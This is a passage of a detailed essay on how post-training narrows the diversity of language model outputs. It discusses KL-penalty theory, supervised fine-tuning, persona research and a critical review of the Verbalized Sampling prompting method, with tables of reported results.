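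Xiao and colleagues also designed a different penalty, which brought the models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. But in their main Llama experiment, the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.79 under the new penalty and 1.05 under the standard one, so a model can match people's preferences more closely and still give less varied answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues go further and argue that collapse is the expected result of optimizing the objective. When rewards differ, a low β concentrates probability on the answer with the highest reward. When rewards are equal, an answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the others, whatever the value of β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula because it counts any nonzero probability as avoiding collapse, whereas GX-Chen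 and colleagues want every good answer to have a high probability.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. The researchers then raised the reward for good answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Many of these runs learned to give both numbers about equally often, so changing the objective was enough to prevent the collapse.

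Diversity fell much less on open-ended chat prompts. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, and the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed. Their modified reward raised that number from 4.0 to as much as 4.6 but didn't restore diversity of meaning. The test with two numbers therefore shows that reward training can cause severe collapse, but not that it usually does.

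*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. Xiao and colleagues instead blame the penalty for preserving the reference model's imbalances. Both can be right, since maximising reward favours the top-scoring answer and the penalty keeps initially rare answers rare. Neither account requires training to erase the missing answers, only to make them improbable, and less biased raters wouldn't fix either cause.

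### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula protects only the responses that the reference model can give, and the reference model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has no KL penalty. Taken to its limit, SFT gives all the probability to the example answers, so a prompt with one example would end up with one response. Developers stop long before that, but SFT still moves the model in that direction. Zhang and colleagues found that about 70% of Tülu's loss of diversity happened during SFT, before any reward training, so the formula doesn't apply to most of that loss.

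SFT may displace more of a model's earlier behaviour than reinforcement learning does. Lambert explains that SFT must assign probability to every example answer, including those the model would never have written, which can take probability away from what the model did before. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model samples itself, and it can increase reward while leaving older behaviour alone. Lambert is writing about prior knowledge, though, and a model can keep its knowledge while its answers to any one prompt become narrower.

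Some reinforcement learning has no penalty either. Olmo 3 leaves it out of its reinforcement learning stage. Without the penalty, the ideal model gives only the answers with the highest reward, and nothing in the objective preserves the other answers.

Even with a penalty, training may not reach the ideal result. In the test with two numbers, both answers had the same reward, so under the formula 1 and 2 should have kept their original proportions. Instead, nearly every run collapsed to a single answer. Most ended on 1, which the starting model preferred, but some ended on 2, which sharpening could not produce.

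*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how training can make some correct answers less likely. It shows that under ideal conditions, training with right-or-wrong rewards never lowers the probability of a correct answer. But real training draws only a few answers to each prompt, so a correct answer that isn't drawn gets no reward. Once the model is fairly confident in the correct answers that are drawn, raising their probability lowers that of all other answers, because the probabilities have to add up to one. The missing answer is then even less likely to be drawn next time.

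They demonstrated this with a toy classifier that had to label a Persian cat, where both "cat" and "Persian" counted as correct. Over 500 steps, the classifier always settled on one of the two labels, and chance in the early samples decided which. Drawing more samples at each step delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The same process could explain why some of the Qwen runs ended on 2. If chance decides which answers survive, the answers missing from an aligned model may include those the base model gave most often.

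The formula also treats each prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts share the same weights, so training on one can change the responses to others. As Fan and colleagues trained their classifier only on Persian cats, the probability that it labelled a Siamese cat correctly fell, and it fell faster when the two breeds had more features in common. Training a language model to prefer one coffee joke might similarly make it lose some of its jokes about tea, even though no rater compared the tea jokes.

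Shared weights are a problem for the idea that prompts can recover lost range. A new prompt helps only if training has narrowed the model's answers to that prompt less than its answers to the ordinary one. If the narrowing spreads easily between similar requests, rewording a request won't avoid it. The classifier had only four labels and described each animal with four numbers, so we can't infer from it how far the narrowing spreads in a large language model.

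### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Another argument that responses survive alignment is how little training an assistant needs. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training, and got a capable assistant. *LIMA*, their paper on the experiment, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

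*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) supported the hypothesis in two ways. The researchers compared each token in aligned models' answers with the token the corresponding base model would have chosen at that point. The tokens mostly matched, and many of the differences were in stylistic words such as greetings and disclaimers. The researchers also got base models to answer like assistants without further training by putting a few example conversations in the prompt.

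These results imply that models have hidden creative range only if the post-training that developers actually do is as light as in these experiments, and a change of style leaves that range intact.

The first step is doubtful because developers may not stop at 1,000 examples, even if that many are enough. Tülu 3's fine-tuning collection was more than 900 times as large, and two more training stages followed. Heavy training may remove some abilities that light training would leave intact.

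The second step is doubtful because style is a large part of creative range. A model that learns to answer every request in a cheerful, tidy voice may stop writing bleak or untidy stories, even though its knowledge is unchanged. Choosing one of the many styles a base model can produce therefore narrows its answers.

The token comparison is also limited because researchers start only from the aligned model's answer and check whether the base model would have chosen the same tokens. If a base model tells 50 coffee jokes and an aligned model tells one of them, their choices will often match, especially once the joke is under way. To learn about range, a researcher would have to measure how probable the base model's other 49 jokes are under the aligned model.

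More recent tests have mostly used problems with correct answers. According to Fan and colleagues, several studies from 2025 found that base models could often match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when researchers gave both many attempts. This supports the claim that the later training adds little new ability. But the cases where the base model did better are evidence against the idea that training takes nothing away.

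Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt, while the trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 60% of them and the base model about 10%. With 50 attempts at each, the base model solves over 99% and the trained model still solves 60%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often has this effect, improving single attempts but worsening results over many, and that models often lose skills they had before.

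These findings favour a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which most of an assistant's abilities come from its base model. This can be true even if the assistant has lost some of the base model's abilities. The results on mathematics also do not carry over directly to stories, because writing varied stories requires many good answers rather than the single one needed to solve a problem.

### The assistant as one character among many

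A base model learns to continue text by all kinds of people, so it has to predict what a comedian, a grieving poet or an angry customer would write next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a model as something like an author with a huge cast of characters, or personas. In this view, post-training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, including its personality and sense of humour.

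The persona selection model describes post-training as weighing evidence about what the Assistant is like. The language model starts with many hypotheses, and each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of those who wouldn't. In this account, the result is still a distribution over characters, and a prompt supplies further evidence that can shift it again.

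This suggests an explanation for the coffee jokes. A crowd of writers would tell many different jokes, but a single character with a settled sense of humour would probably repeat itself if asked the same question five times with no memory of its earlier answers. If so, the other jokes belong to characters who are still in the model, and a prompt that calls for one of those characters could produce them again.

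The mathematics of the persona account resembles the formula for reward training. A character's new weight is its old weight multiplied by how well it predicts the training examples, so the weight reaches zero only if an example rules the character out completely. It can still become tiny. If the Assistant is ten times as likely as a comedian to produce each example, six examples reduce the comedian's weight relative to the Assistant's by a factor of a million. Prompts can do more under the persona account than under the reward formula, because a request to write as a comedian is strong evidence for the comedian. However, this account describes what training seems to do, and nobody has proved that training must work this way.

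Some evidence comes from the odd ways training generalises. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Its answers to unrelated questions then read as if they came from the nineteenth century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. The bird names didn't contain this information, so the training seems to have selected a kind of speaker the model could already imitate.

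Researchers also study a model's internal activity by training a program called a sparse autoencoder to break it into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on its post-trained version, which makes it less likely that post-training rebuilds the model's concepts from scratch. However, the concepts may not affect the output in the same ways after post-training.

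In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the characters directly in the internal activity of three aligned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles and recorded its average activity in each role. The direction along which the roles differed most was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, tricksters and ghosts were at the other. The models' default behaviour was almost at the consultant extreme.

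When Lu and colleagues compared the default with each role, "poet" was among the least similar roles for both Gemma and Qwen, as was "comedian" for Qwen. These models' ordinary answers therefore come from a state far from those they enter when playing creative characters. Pushing the models' internal activity away from the Assistant made them more willing to become other characters, and pushing harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

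They also found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that the model learned these distinctions before post-training. But they measured the base model's activity on text that the aligned model had written. The base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads that text, but the aligned model may still have lost the ability to write some of what the base model could.

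Marks and colleagues don't think that the Assistant explains everything a model does, and they accept that post-training can teach new abilities. They also note that some requests make an aligned model produce text like a base model's instead of answering as the Assistant. This supports the view that the base model's behaviour survives training, since prompts can still elicit at least some of it.

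A model that can still play many characters may not give varied responses as any one of them. Lu and colleagues tested whether models stayed in role, not whether a model playing a bard wrote varied poems. Each character could repeat its own favourite joke as reliably as the Assistant does. Requesting a different character each time would produce variety, but this would only be evidence of steerability. In Murthy and colleagues' experiment, invented personas added less variety than shuffled, unrelated text did.

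## A prompt that recovers much of the lost diversity

If post-training makes responses rare without removing them, a different prompt may bring some of them back. The best-known attempt is Verbalized Sampling. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues released their paper on 1 October 2025, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists it for 2026. They report, in both the original paper and the abstract on the conference site, that the prompt makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request does.

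### The prompt and its variants

The ready-to-use version of the prompt goes before the user's request. It tells the model to answer every query with five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution.

Zhang and colleagues show five jokes about coffee that a model returned, each with a probability. One says that coffee shows affection by giving you a "latte love" (0.18), another that sad coffee is "depresso" (0.10), and a third that cold brew is coffee that took a gap year (0.07). The mugging joke isn't on the list. The five probabilities add up to 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for jokes that aren't listed. The model writes these numbers as text, just as it writes the jokes, and they may have little to do with the probabilities the software uses for sampling. Since the method doesn't need the real probabilities, it works even on models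 that people can use only through a chat window.

The prompt has three variants. VS-Standard is the request as described. VS-CoT (for "chain of thought") adds an instruction to think step by step first. VS-Multi adds a follow-up request for five more responses with their probabilities, so that the model has its earlier responses in context.

A user can also tune how unusual the responses are by asking only for those with probabilities below a threshold. If the stated probabilities were accurate, five responses below 0.1 would together cover less than half of the distribution, and five below 0.001 would cover less than 0.5% of it. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the diversity of poems, stories and jokes rose as the threshold fell. The lower number may just cue the model to be less typical, which wouldn't require accurate probability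 estimates.

Asking for more responses at once also raises diversity, but the researchers noticed that quality suffers when the number is too large. They used five responses for creative writing. The exact wording matters less, since asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" also increased diversity.

### Why asking for a distribution might help

Different prompts have different typical answers. The most typical reply to a request for one coffee joke is a very familiar joke. But a list of five coffee jokes rarely contains the same joke five times, so the most typical reply to a request for five is a varied list. A model that always gives the most typical reply would therefore tell the same joke whenever someone asks for one, but still produce some variety when someone asks for five.

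Zhang and colleagues turn this into a proof by assuming the worst case, in which the aligned model has collapsed so completely that it gives only one output to any given prompt. They then compare three kinds of request:

- When the user asks for one joke, the output is always the joke that the base model considers most likely.
- When the user asks for k jokes, the output is always the same list. Someone who picks from it at random gets each joke with probability 1/k, regardless of how common each joke was in the base model.
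- When the user asks for k jokes with probabilities, the output is a fixed list of jokes y₁ to yₖ with stated probabilities p₁ to pₖ. Someone who picks according to those probabilities gets joke yᵢ with probability pᵢ.

The third request is the only one that can reproduce an uneven distribution. If the list included every response the base model could give, and each stated probability satisfied

$$p_i = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$$

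then picking from the list would match the base model exactly, even though the aligned model never varied its output. If the stated probabilities were each wrong by at most some amount ε, the resulting distribution would be wrong by at most ε for each response.

This proves that a collapsed model's output could contain the whole distribution, but not that any model would write such an output. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate. In practice, they would be accurate only if the model still had, after post-training, both the missing jokes and good estimates of how common each one is. A list of five jokes also leaves out most of the distribution when hundreds are possible.

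The creative-writing experiments don't follow the proof closely either. They count all five responses equally, so the stated probabilities can affect the scores only by influencing what the model writes. Real models also vary their lists, which adds to the measured diversity, whereas a fully collapsed model would return the same five jokes every time. The proof therefore can't show whether asking for probabilities works better than asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did no better than asking for all the answers at once.

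### Results for poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested ten aligned models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks with 100 items each. The models continued poems from PoemHunter.com, continued stories from a collection of book excerpts, and wrote jokes on topics from Reddit's dad jokes forum. Every method produced 30 responses per item. This took 30 requests with direct prompting, which asks for one answer at a time, and six with VS-Standard.

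The diversity scores below are averages over the models, on the same scale as the earlier Tülu figures.

| Task | Direct prompting | VS-Standard | VS-CoT | VS-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.8 |

VS-Standard multiplied diversity by 1.9 for poems, 1.6 for stories and 2.1 for jokes. A score of 100 isn't realistic on any of these tasks, because 30 poems with the same first line will always have something in common.

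In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye." Prompted directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote one about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song. Some other examples are less impressive. A set of five jokes about fairy tales still included one that direct prompting had produced twice, about Cinderella running away from the ball, and another joke had a garbled punchline.

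People also noticed the difference. For each task, 30 annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct prompting | VS-Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 3.01 |

The gain was largest for jokes. It was smallest for stories, partly because the annotators already considered the directly prompted stories fairly different from each other. The annotators agreed well about stories and jokes but only moderately about poems. The paper's introduction reports a 25.7% improvement in "human evaluation scores", which matches the increase in the poem ratings apart from rounding. These ratings measure how different the outputs were, so they aren't evidence that people thought the writing was better.

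### Whether quality suffers

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. The average score for poems was 61.9 with direct prompting, 61.0 with VS-Standard, 64.7 with VS-CoT and 66.4 with VS-Multi. VS-Standard therefore seems to add variety with almost no loss of quality, but the scores for individual models are less uniform. Each cell in the following table lists diversity first and quality second.

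| Model | Direct prompting | VS-Standard | VS-CoT | VS-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4 / 61.1 | 14.8 / 56.5 | 15.0 / 57.8 | 13.8 / 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 / 68.6 | 15.2 / 63.7 | 25.6 / 60.5 | 16.2 / 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 / 60.6 | 17.0 / 69.7 | 29.0 / 70.1 | 21.6 / 71.5 |

VS-Standard lowered the quality of both GPT models' poems by almost five points but raised the quality of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by nine. VS-CoT made GPT-4.1's poems far more diverse but lowered their quality by eight points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged its own poems, but any bias toward its own style should also have raised the scores of the poems it wrote when prompted directly.

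VS-Multi did best by this standard. In all three models it raised diversity by at least half, and quality stayed the same or improved. This is good evidence for the weak form of the hidden-range claim, though it would be stronger if human readers had rated the quality.

An experiment with math problems tested the value of the extra variety by a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style questions per prompting method. Another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the questions and solutions. The small models' average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 32.8% before this training, 30.6% after training on directly prompted questions, 36.1% after training on questions from VS-Standard, and 37.5% after training on those from VS-Multi. Nonsensical questions could score well on diversity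 but would be unlikely to teach a model mathematics, so the extra variety was probably useful, at least for math questions.

Verbalized Sampling also works alongside the sampling settings that others have used against mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. VS-Standard gave a better balance of diversity and quality than direct prompting, and changing the temperature could improve the balance further. The prompt and the temperature seem to do different things, because a new prompt changes which tokens are likely before the temperature rescales their probabilities.

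### Larger gains in larger models

Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models benefit more. They compared two larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their smaller relatives, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. VS-Standard added an average of 9.6 points of diversity in the larger models and 6.4 in the smaller ones, while VS-CoT added 15.4 and 6.8. VS-Standard also reduced quality less in the larger models.

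Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, and their results don't always match. On poems, VS-Standard added 4.6 points for GPT-4.1 but 6.4 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the prompt. The model has to write several responses, estimate a probability for each and format everything correctly, which leaves weaker models with less capacity for the writing itself. If they are right, the size of the gain depends on both how well a model follows complicated instructions and how much range it has left, so a small gain in a weak model would be poor evidence that its range is gone.

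### How much of the loss Tülu recovered

Unlike these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' Tülu 3 experiment includes a base model, so it can show what fraction of the lost diversity came back. With direct prompting, the poem score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final training stage.

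The paper's introduction says that the method "recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity". This is the share retained after DPO, and it implies a score of about 30.3. Direct prompting already retained 23.8%, so the share of the gap closed is smaller:

$$\frac{30.3 - 10.8}{45.4 - 10.8} = \frac{19.5}{34.6} \approx 56\%$$

| After DPO | Diversity | Share retained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
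| Direct prompting | 10.8 | 23.8% | 0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | about 30.3 | 66.8% | about 56% |
| Base model, for comparison | 45.4 | 100% | 100% |

Verbalized Sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the lost diversity and left about 15 points missing.

The results at each stage show where those 15 points were lost. After SFT, direct prompting scored 24.6 points below the base model, and Verbalized Sampling closed a little under 40% of that gap. DPO then lowered the direct prompting score by another 10 points but barely changed the Verbalized Sampling score. The drop in direct prompting raised the share of the gap closed to 56%.

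This suggests that the two stages affected the model differently. The loss from DPO looks like a clear case of suppression, because training made answers to one kind of prompt less varied but left answers to another about as varied as before. This loss also fits the theory of typicality bias.

The remaining shortfall comes from SFT. It was already there before any preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drop and point out that models need SFT to follow instructions. Without it, a model couldn't reliably respond to the method's request for five poems and their probabilities.

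A better prompt might recover some of the missing 15 points, or SFT might have removed that part of the range. Some of the missing diversity may also have been poor output not worth recovering. The paper's main text doesn't say how the researchers prompted or sampled from the base model, and it gives no quality scores for this experiment. The 56% figure comes from one model family and one task, so it may not hold for stories or for other models.

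### Naming US states

A diversity score doesn't measure whether the recovered poems resemble the ones the base model would have written, because any 30 poems that differ enough from one another will score well. A test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, because it compares a model's answers with a reference distribution instead of with each other.

The researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with their probabilities and averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials. They compared the result with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of text for training language models. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.12. Direct prompting, by contrast, kept returning a few states such as California and Texas.

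To see how close that match is, suppose every state were equally likely in the reference. A model that overstated the probability of half the states by 48% and understated the other half by 48% would have a divergence of about 0.12 (using natural logarithms).

The test measures how well the model can describe the relative frequency of state names, which is not quite the same as recovering its base model's distribution. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which Anthropic hasn't published. Even a perfect record of that data wouldn't show what the base model would output when asked to name a state, because writers mention states for many reasons besides answering that question. A model could also do well on the test if it had learned that California is more prominent than Vermont, without any access to the probabilities it had before post-training.

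There is also some doubt about which distribution the answers should match. In the anonymous version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, the figure for this example uses an even spread across the states as its reference line. The frequencies in RedPajama are uneven, so a model can't match both. Someone who wants varied answers might prefer the even spread, but the answers would have to match the uneven frequencies to support the claim that Verbalized Sampling brings back what the model learned from its training text.

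In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted the answers models gave rather than relying on the probabilities the models stated. They used 40 questions like "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 answers per question with each method. Averaged across models, the results were as follows.

| | Direct prompting | VS-Standard |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from RedPajama frequencies | 14.43 | 3.50 |
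| Coverage of the correct answers | 10% | 67% |
| Answers that were correct | 100% | 96% |

The increase in coverage is large, and only four answers in 100 were wrong. But part of the increase comes from asking for 20 answers at a time in this experiment. A model that listed 20 different states in one reply had already covered 40% of them, while direct prompting would have needed at least 20 requests to do the same.

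The divergence of 3.50 is also much higher than the 0.12 for stated probabilities. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different questions and models, and because KL divergence can become very large when one distribution lacks answers that the other contains. Still, the gap is what we would expect if models are better at describing a realistic spread of answers than at producing one. State names are also an easy case because a model can list all 50 from memory, which it can't do for the poems that could follow a given first line.

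## What one successful prompt proves and what it does not

Verbalized Sampling made aligned models' answers more varied without any further training. The step from this result to a hidden ability has four premises:

- The prompt didn't change the model's weights.
- The prompt contained neither the answers nor examples of them.
- The answers were acceptable, so the extra variety wasn't just noise.
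- The model gave these answers far more often than chance would.

If all four hold, the aligned model could already produce the answers, because nothing else could have supplied them.

Verbalized Sampling meets the second premise especially well. Its ready-to-use prompt has about 40 words, none of them about the subject of the request. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of general instruction for 100 poems, 100 stories and 100 joke topics, and no fixed set of 40 words could contain both jokes about an octopus and the next lines of a poem about grief. A long, tailored prompt would be weaker evidence than a short, general one. If someone wrote 600 words of advice on coffee jokes, with suggested themes, settings and comic devices, the jokes might be just as varied, but much of the variety could come from the advice.

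One successful prompt shows that the model can produce more varied output than it does by default. The variety it produces with that prompt is a lower bound, since a better prompt might bring out more. For Tülu, the bound is a little over half of the lost diversity.

One successful prompt doesn't prove that post-training suppressed the base model's original range and that the prompt restored it. The prompt also changed the task, and a diversity score doesn't show which of the base model's answers, if any, were recovered.

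### Answers written in view of each other

With direct prompting, a model answers 30 separate requests without access to its earlier answers. When it writes a list, it has the earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them. A model that gives the same joke in response to separate requests might therefore still produce five different ones in a list.

This difference can greatly raise a diversity score even if the model's preferences stay the same. For example, the lopsided model from earlier can tell 50 jokes but tells the mugging joke 90% of the time. Suppose again that different jokes have a similarity of 0, and that we collect 30 answers in each of three ways.

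| How the 30 answers arise | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| 30 separate requests | 19 |
| Six lists of five, with the same preferences but no repeats within a list | 95 |
| One fixed list of five jokes, returned six times | 83 |

The model in the third row has collapsed completely and gives the same output every time, yet its score is more than four times the first row's. Lists are therefore good evidence of what a model can produce, but poor evidence of how evenly it would spread those outputs across separate answers.

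Many users won't care whether the randomness comes from the model or from the software around it. The software can ask the model for five jokes and show only one, picked at random, so the user gets varied answers to separate requests.

A prompt that adds variety while still asking for one answer at a time avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues used one as a baseline, asking the model to think step by step before giving a single answer. This raised diversity from 30.0 to 39.9 for jokes, but only from 11.4 to 12.2 for poems and from 22.2 to 23.2 for stories. By this stricter test, the models recovered some variety in jokes but hardly any in poems or stories.

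### How much a plain list recovers

If asking for a list produces most of the gain from VS-Standard, asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. List prompting, such as "Tell me five jokes about coffee", can test this because it leaves out the probabilities. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for direct prompting, list prompting and VS-Standard. The last column is the gain from list prompting divided by the gain from VS-Standard.

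| Task and measure | Direct | List | VS-Standard | List's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |
| Questions with many right answers, coverage | 10% | 64% | 67% | 95% |
| Math questions, accuracy after training on them | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 67% |
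| Poems, human rating of variety | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories, human rating of variety | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes, human rating of variety | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |

Asking for a plain list gives nearly the whole gain for jokes and short factual answers. Asking for "another joke" in the same conversation gives 85% of the gain in joke diversity, so the gain seems to come mainly from seeing the earlier jokes. For poems and stories, the same request gives only about a third of the gain.

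Verbalized Sampling has a larger advantage in the human ratings than in the automatic scores. People judged stories from a plain list to be about as similar as directly prompted ones, although the list stories were more varied by the embedding measure. The study was small, with 90 pairs of outputs per task shared among three methods, so the 6% is a rough figure. Still, the Tülu experiment also showed an advantage for Verbalized Sampling. The diversity of list-prompted poems fell as post-training went on, while diversity under Verbalized Sampling stayed about the same after the first stage.

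Asking for probabilities also lowered quality more than asking for a list did. In the two smaller models that Zhang and colleagues compared, quality fell by 4.3 points with VS-Standard and by 2.2 with list prompting. In the two larger models, it fell by 2.7 and 1.1. Some of the extra variety may therefore be weaker writing.

### Independent comparisons

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (April 2026) tested the request for probabilities more directly. The researchers scored answers by diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total, so repeats add nothing to the score and poor answers add little.

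They wrote two prompts that asked for all possible answers, one as part of the user's question and one in the style of the original Verbalized Sampling instruction. They tested each with and without a request for probabilities. These are the scores after 50 answers, in percent.

| Model and type of question | User's question, plain | User's question, with probabilities | VS-style instruction, plain | VS-style instruction, with probabilities |
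|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fixed set of answers | 88.6 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o, fixed set of answers | 89.8 | 84.3 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The open-ended scores are low because a perfect score would take 200 different answers of the highest quality.

The researchers concluded that Verbalized Sampling performs about the same as or worse than their plain request for all answers, and left it out of their main experiments. The comparison is less damaging to Verbalized Sampling when the style of prompt stays the same. Asking for probabilities in the VS-style instruction improved the score in 19 of the 22 comparisons that involved more than one answer, though usually by very little. Asking for them in the user's question made little difference to Llama's score and clearly lowered GPT-4o's.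 The wording of the rest of the prompt often mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' less than they might seem to. The tests covered two models, required every possible answer instead of five, and used a measure that penalises poor answers. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity and quality separately, and their method's largest advantage over plain lists was in long creative writing.

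*No Single Best Model for Diversity* also measured how asking for a list affects quality. Across the 18 models in its main experiments, with a model picked at random for each question, 50 separate requests produced about 14 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all the answers in one list produced about 28 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.7. On another set of questions, listed answers were on average almost two thirds shorter, and later answers in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. A list can double the number of ideas partly because each idea is shorter and less developed. This matters for the third premise because a one-line idea for a story isn't an acceptable substitute for the story itself.

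*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) reports, citing Verbalized Sampling, that prompts for diversity bring only limited gains and substantially reduce quality on open-ended questions that seek information. Its judge scored answers on factual accuracy, supporting evidence, consistency and relevance. Being unusual is more likely to hurt an answer's score on those criteria than to make a joke worse, so the finding limits how far the creative-writing results generalise but doesn't overturn them. The paper also presents a competing method.

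Which prompt works best hardly matters to the question of hidden range. A plain request for five jokes specifies even less content than Verbalized Sampling does, so its success supports the same inference at least as well. The comparisons do weaken Zhang and colleagues' explanation, in which the model recovers its earlier variety by writing out a distribution it learned before post-training. Under their proof, a plain list can produce only equal probabilities for its items. Yet on the questions with many right answers, lists reduced the KL divergence from the frequencies in the RedPajama text collection from 14.43 to 4.27, and adding probabilities lowered it only to 3.50.

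### Stated and sampled probabilities

The probability a model writes next to a joke could match at least three things: how often the aligned model tells that joke when asked for one, how often the base model would have told it, or how often it appears in human writing. The claim that the prompt restores the base model's distribution requires the second, and matching the first or third wouldn't establish it.

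In a second version of Zhang and colleagues' coffee example, the five listed jokes have stated probabilities that add up to 0.47, which leaves at most 0.53 for the mugging joke. If 0.53 were the true chance of getting the mugging joke from an ordinary request, five requests in a row would all produce it only about 4% of the time, yet all five in the example did. So if the same model produced both sets of jokes, its stated probabilities probably described its default behaviour poorly.

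The probabilities a model states may still describe human writing well. In 2024, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared three ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model: reading its probabilities for each answer option, having it write a long sequence of sampled answers, and having it state a percentage for each option. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the stated percentages worked best, and that a model's next-token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

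Newer tests show that models can understand a distribution and still do badly at producing it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to output "1" with a given probability and repeated the request in separate calls. As the requested probability increased, the share of 1s jumped from one extreme to the other instead of rising steadily. This happened with all eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

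When the researchers requested two outputs in one call, the first still followed this all-or-nothing pattern, but the second tended to compensate for it. With ten outputs per call, the number of 1s varied too little. At a requested probability of 10%, most models usually gave exactly one, which would happen in only about 39% of sets of ten independent draws. The models were balancing each list to fit the requested probability, as people do when they make up a series of coin flips. Lists of jokes may get their variety in the same way.

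*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models are often better at recognising whether a sample fits a distribution than at generating one that does. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) describes a significant gap between how well models express probabilities and how well they sample from them. These tests involve coins, numbers and other simple choices, where the right distribution is known. Jokes have no known right distribution, so the probabilities a model states for them are harder to check.

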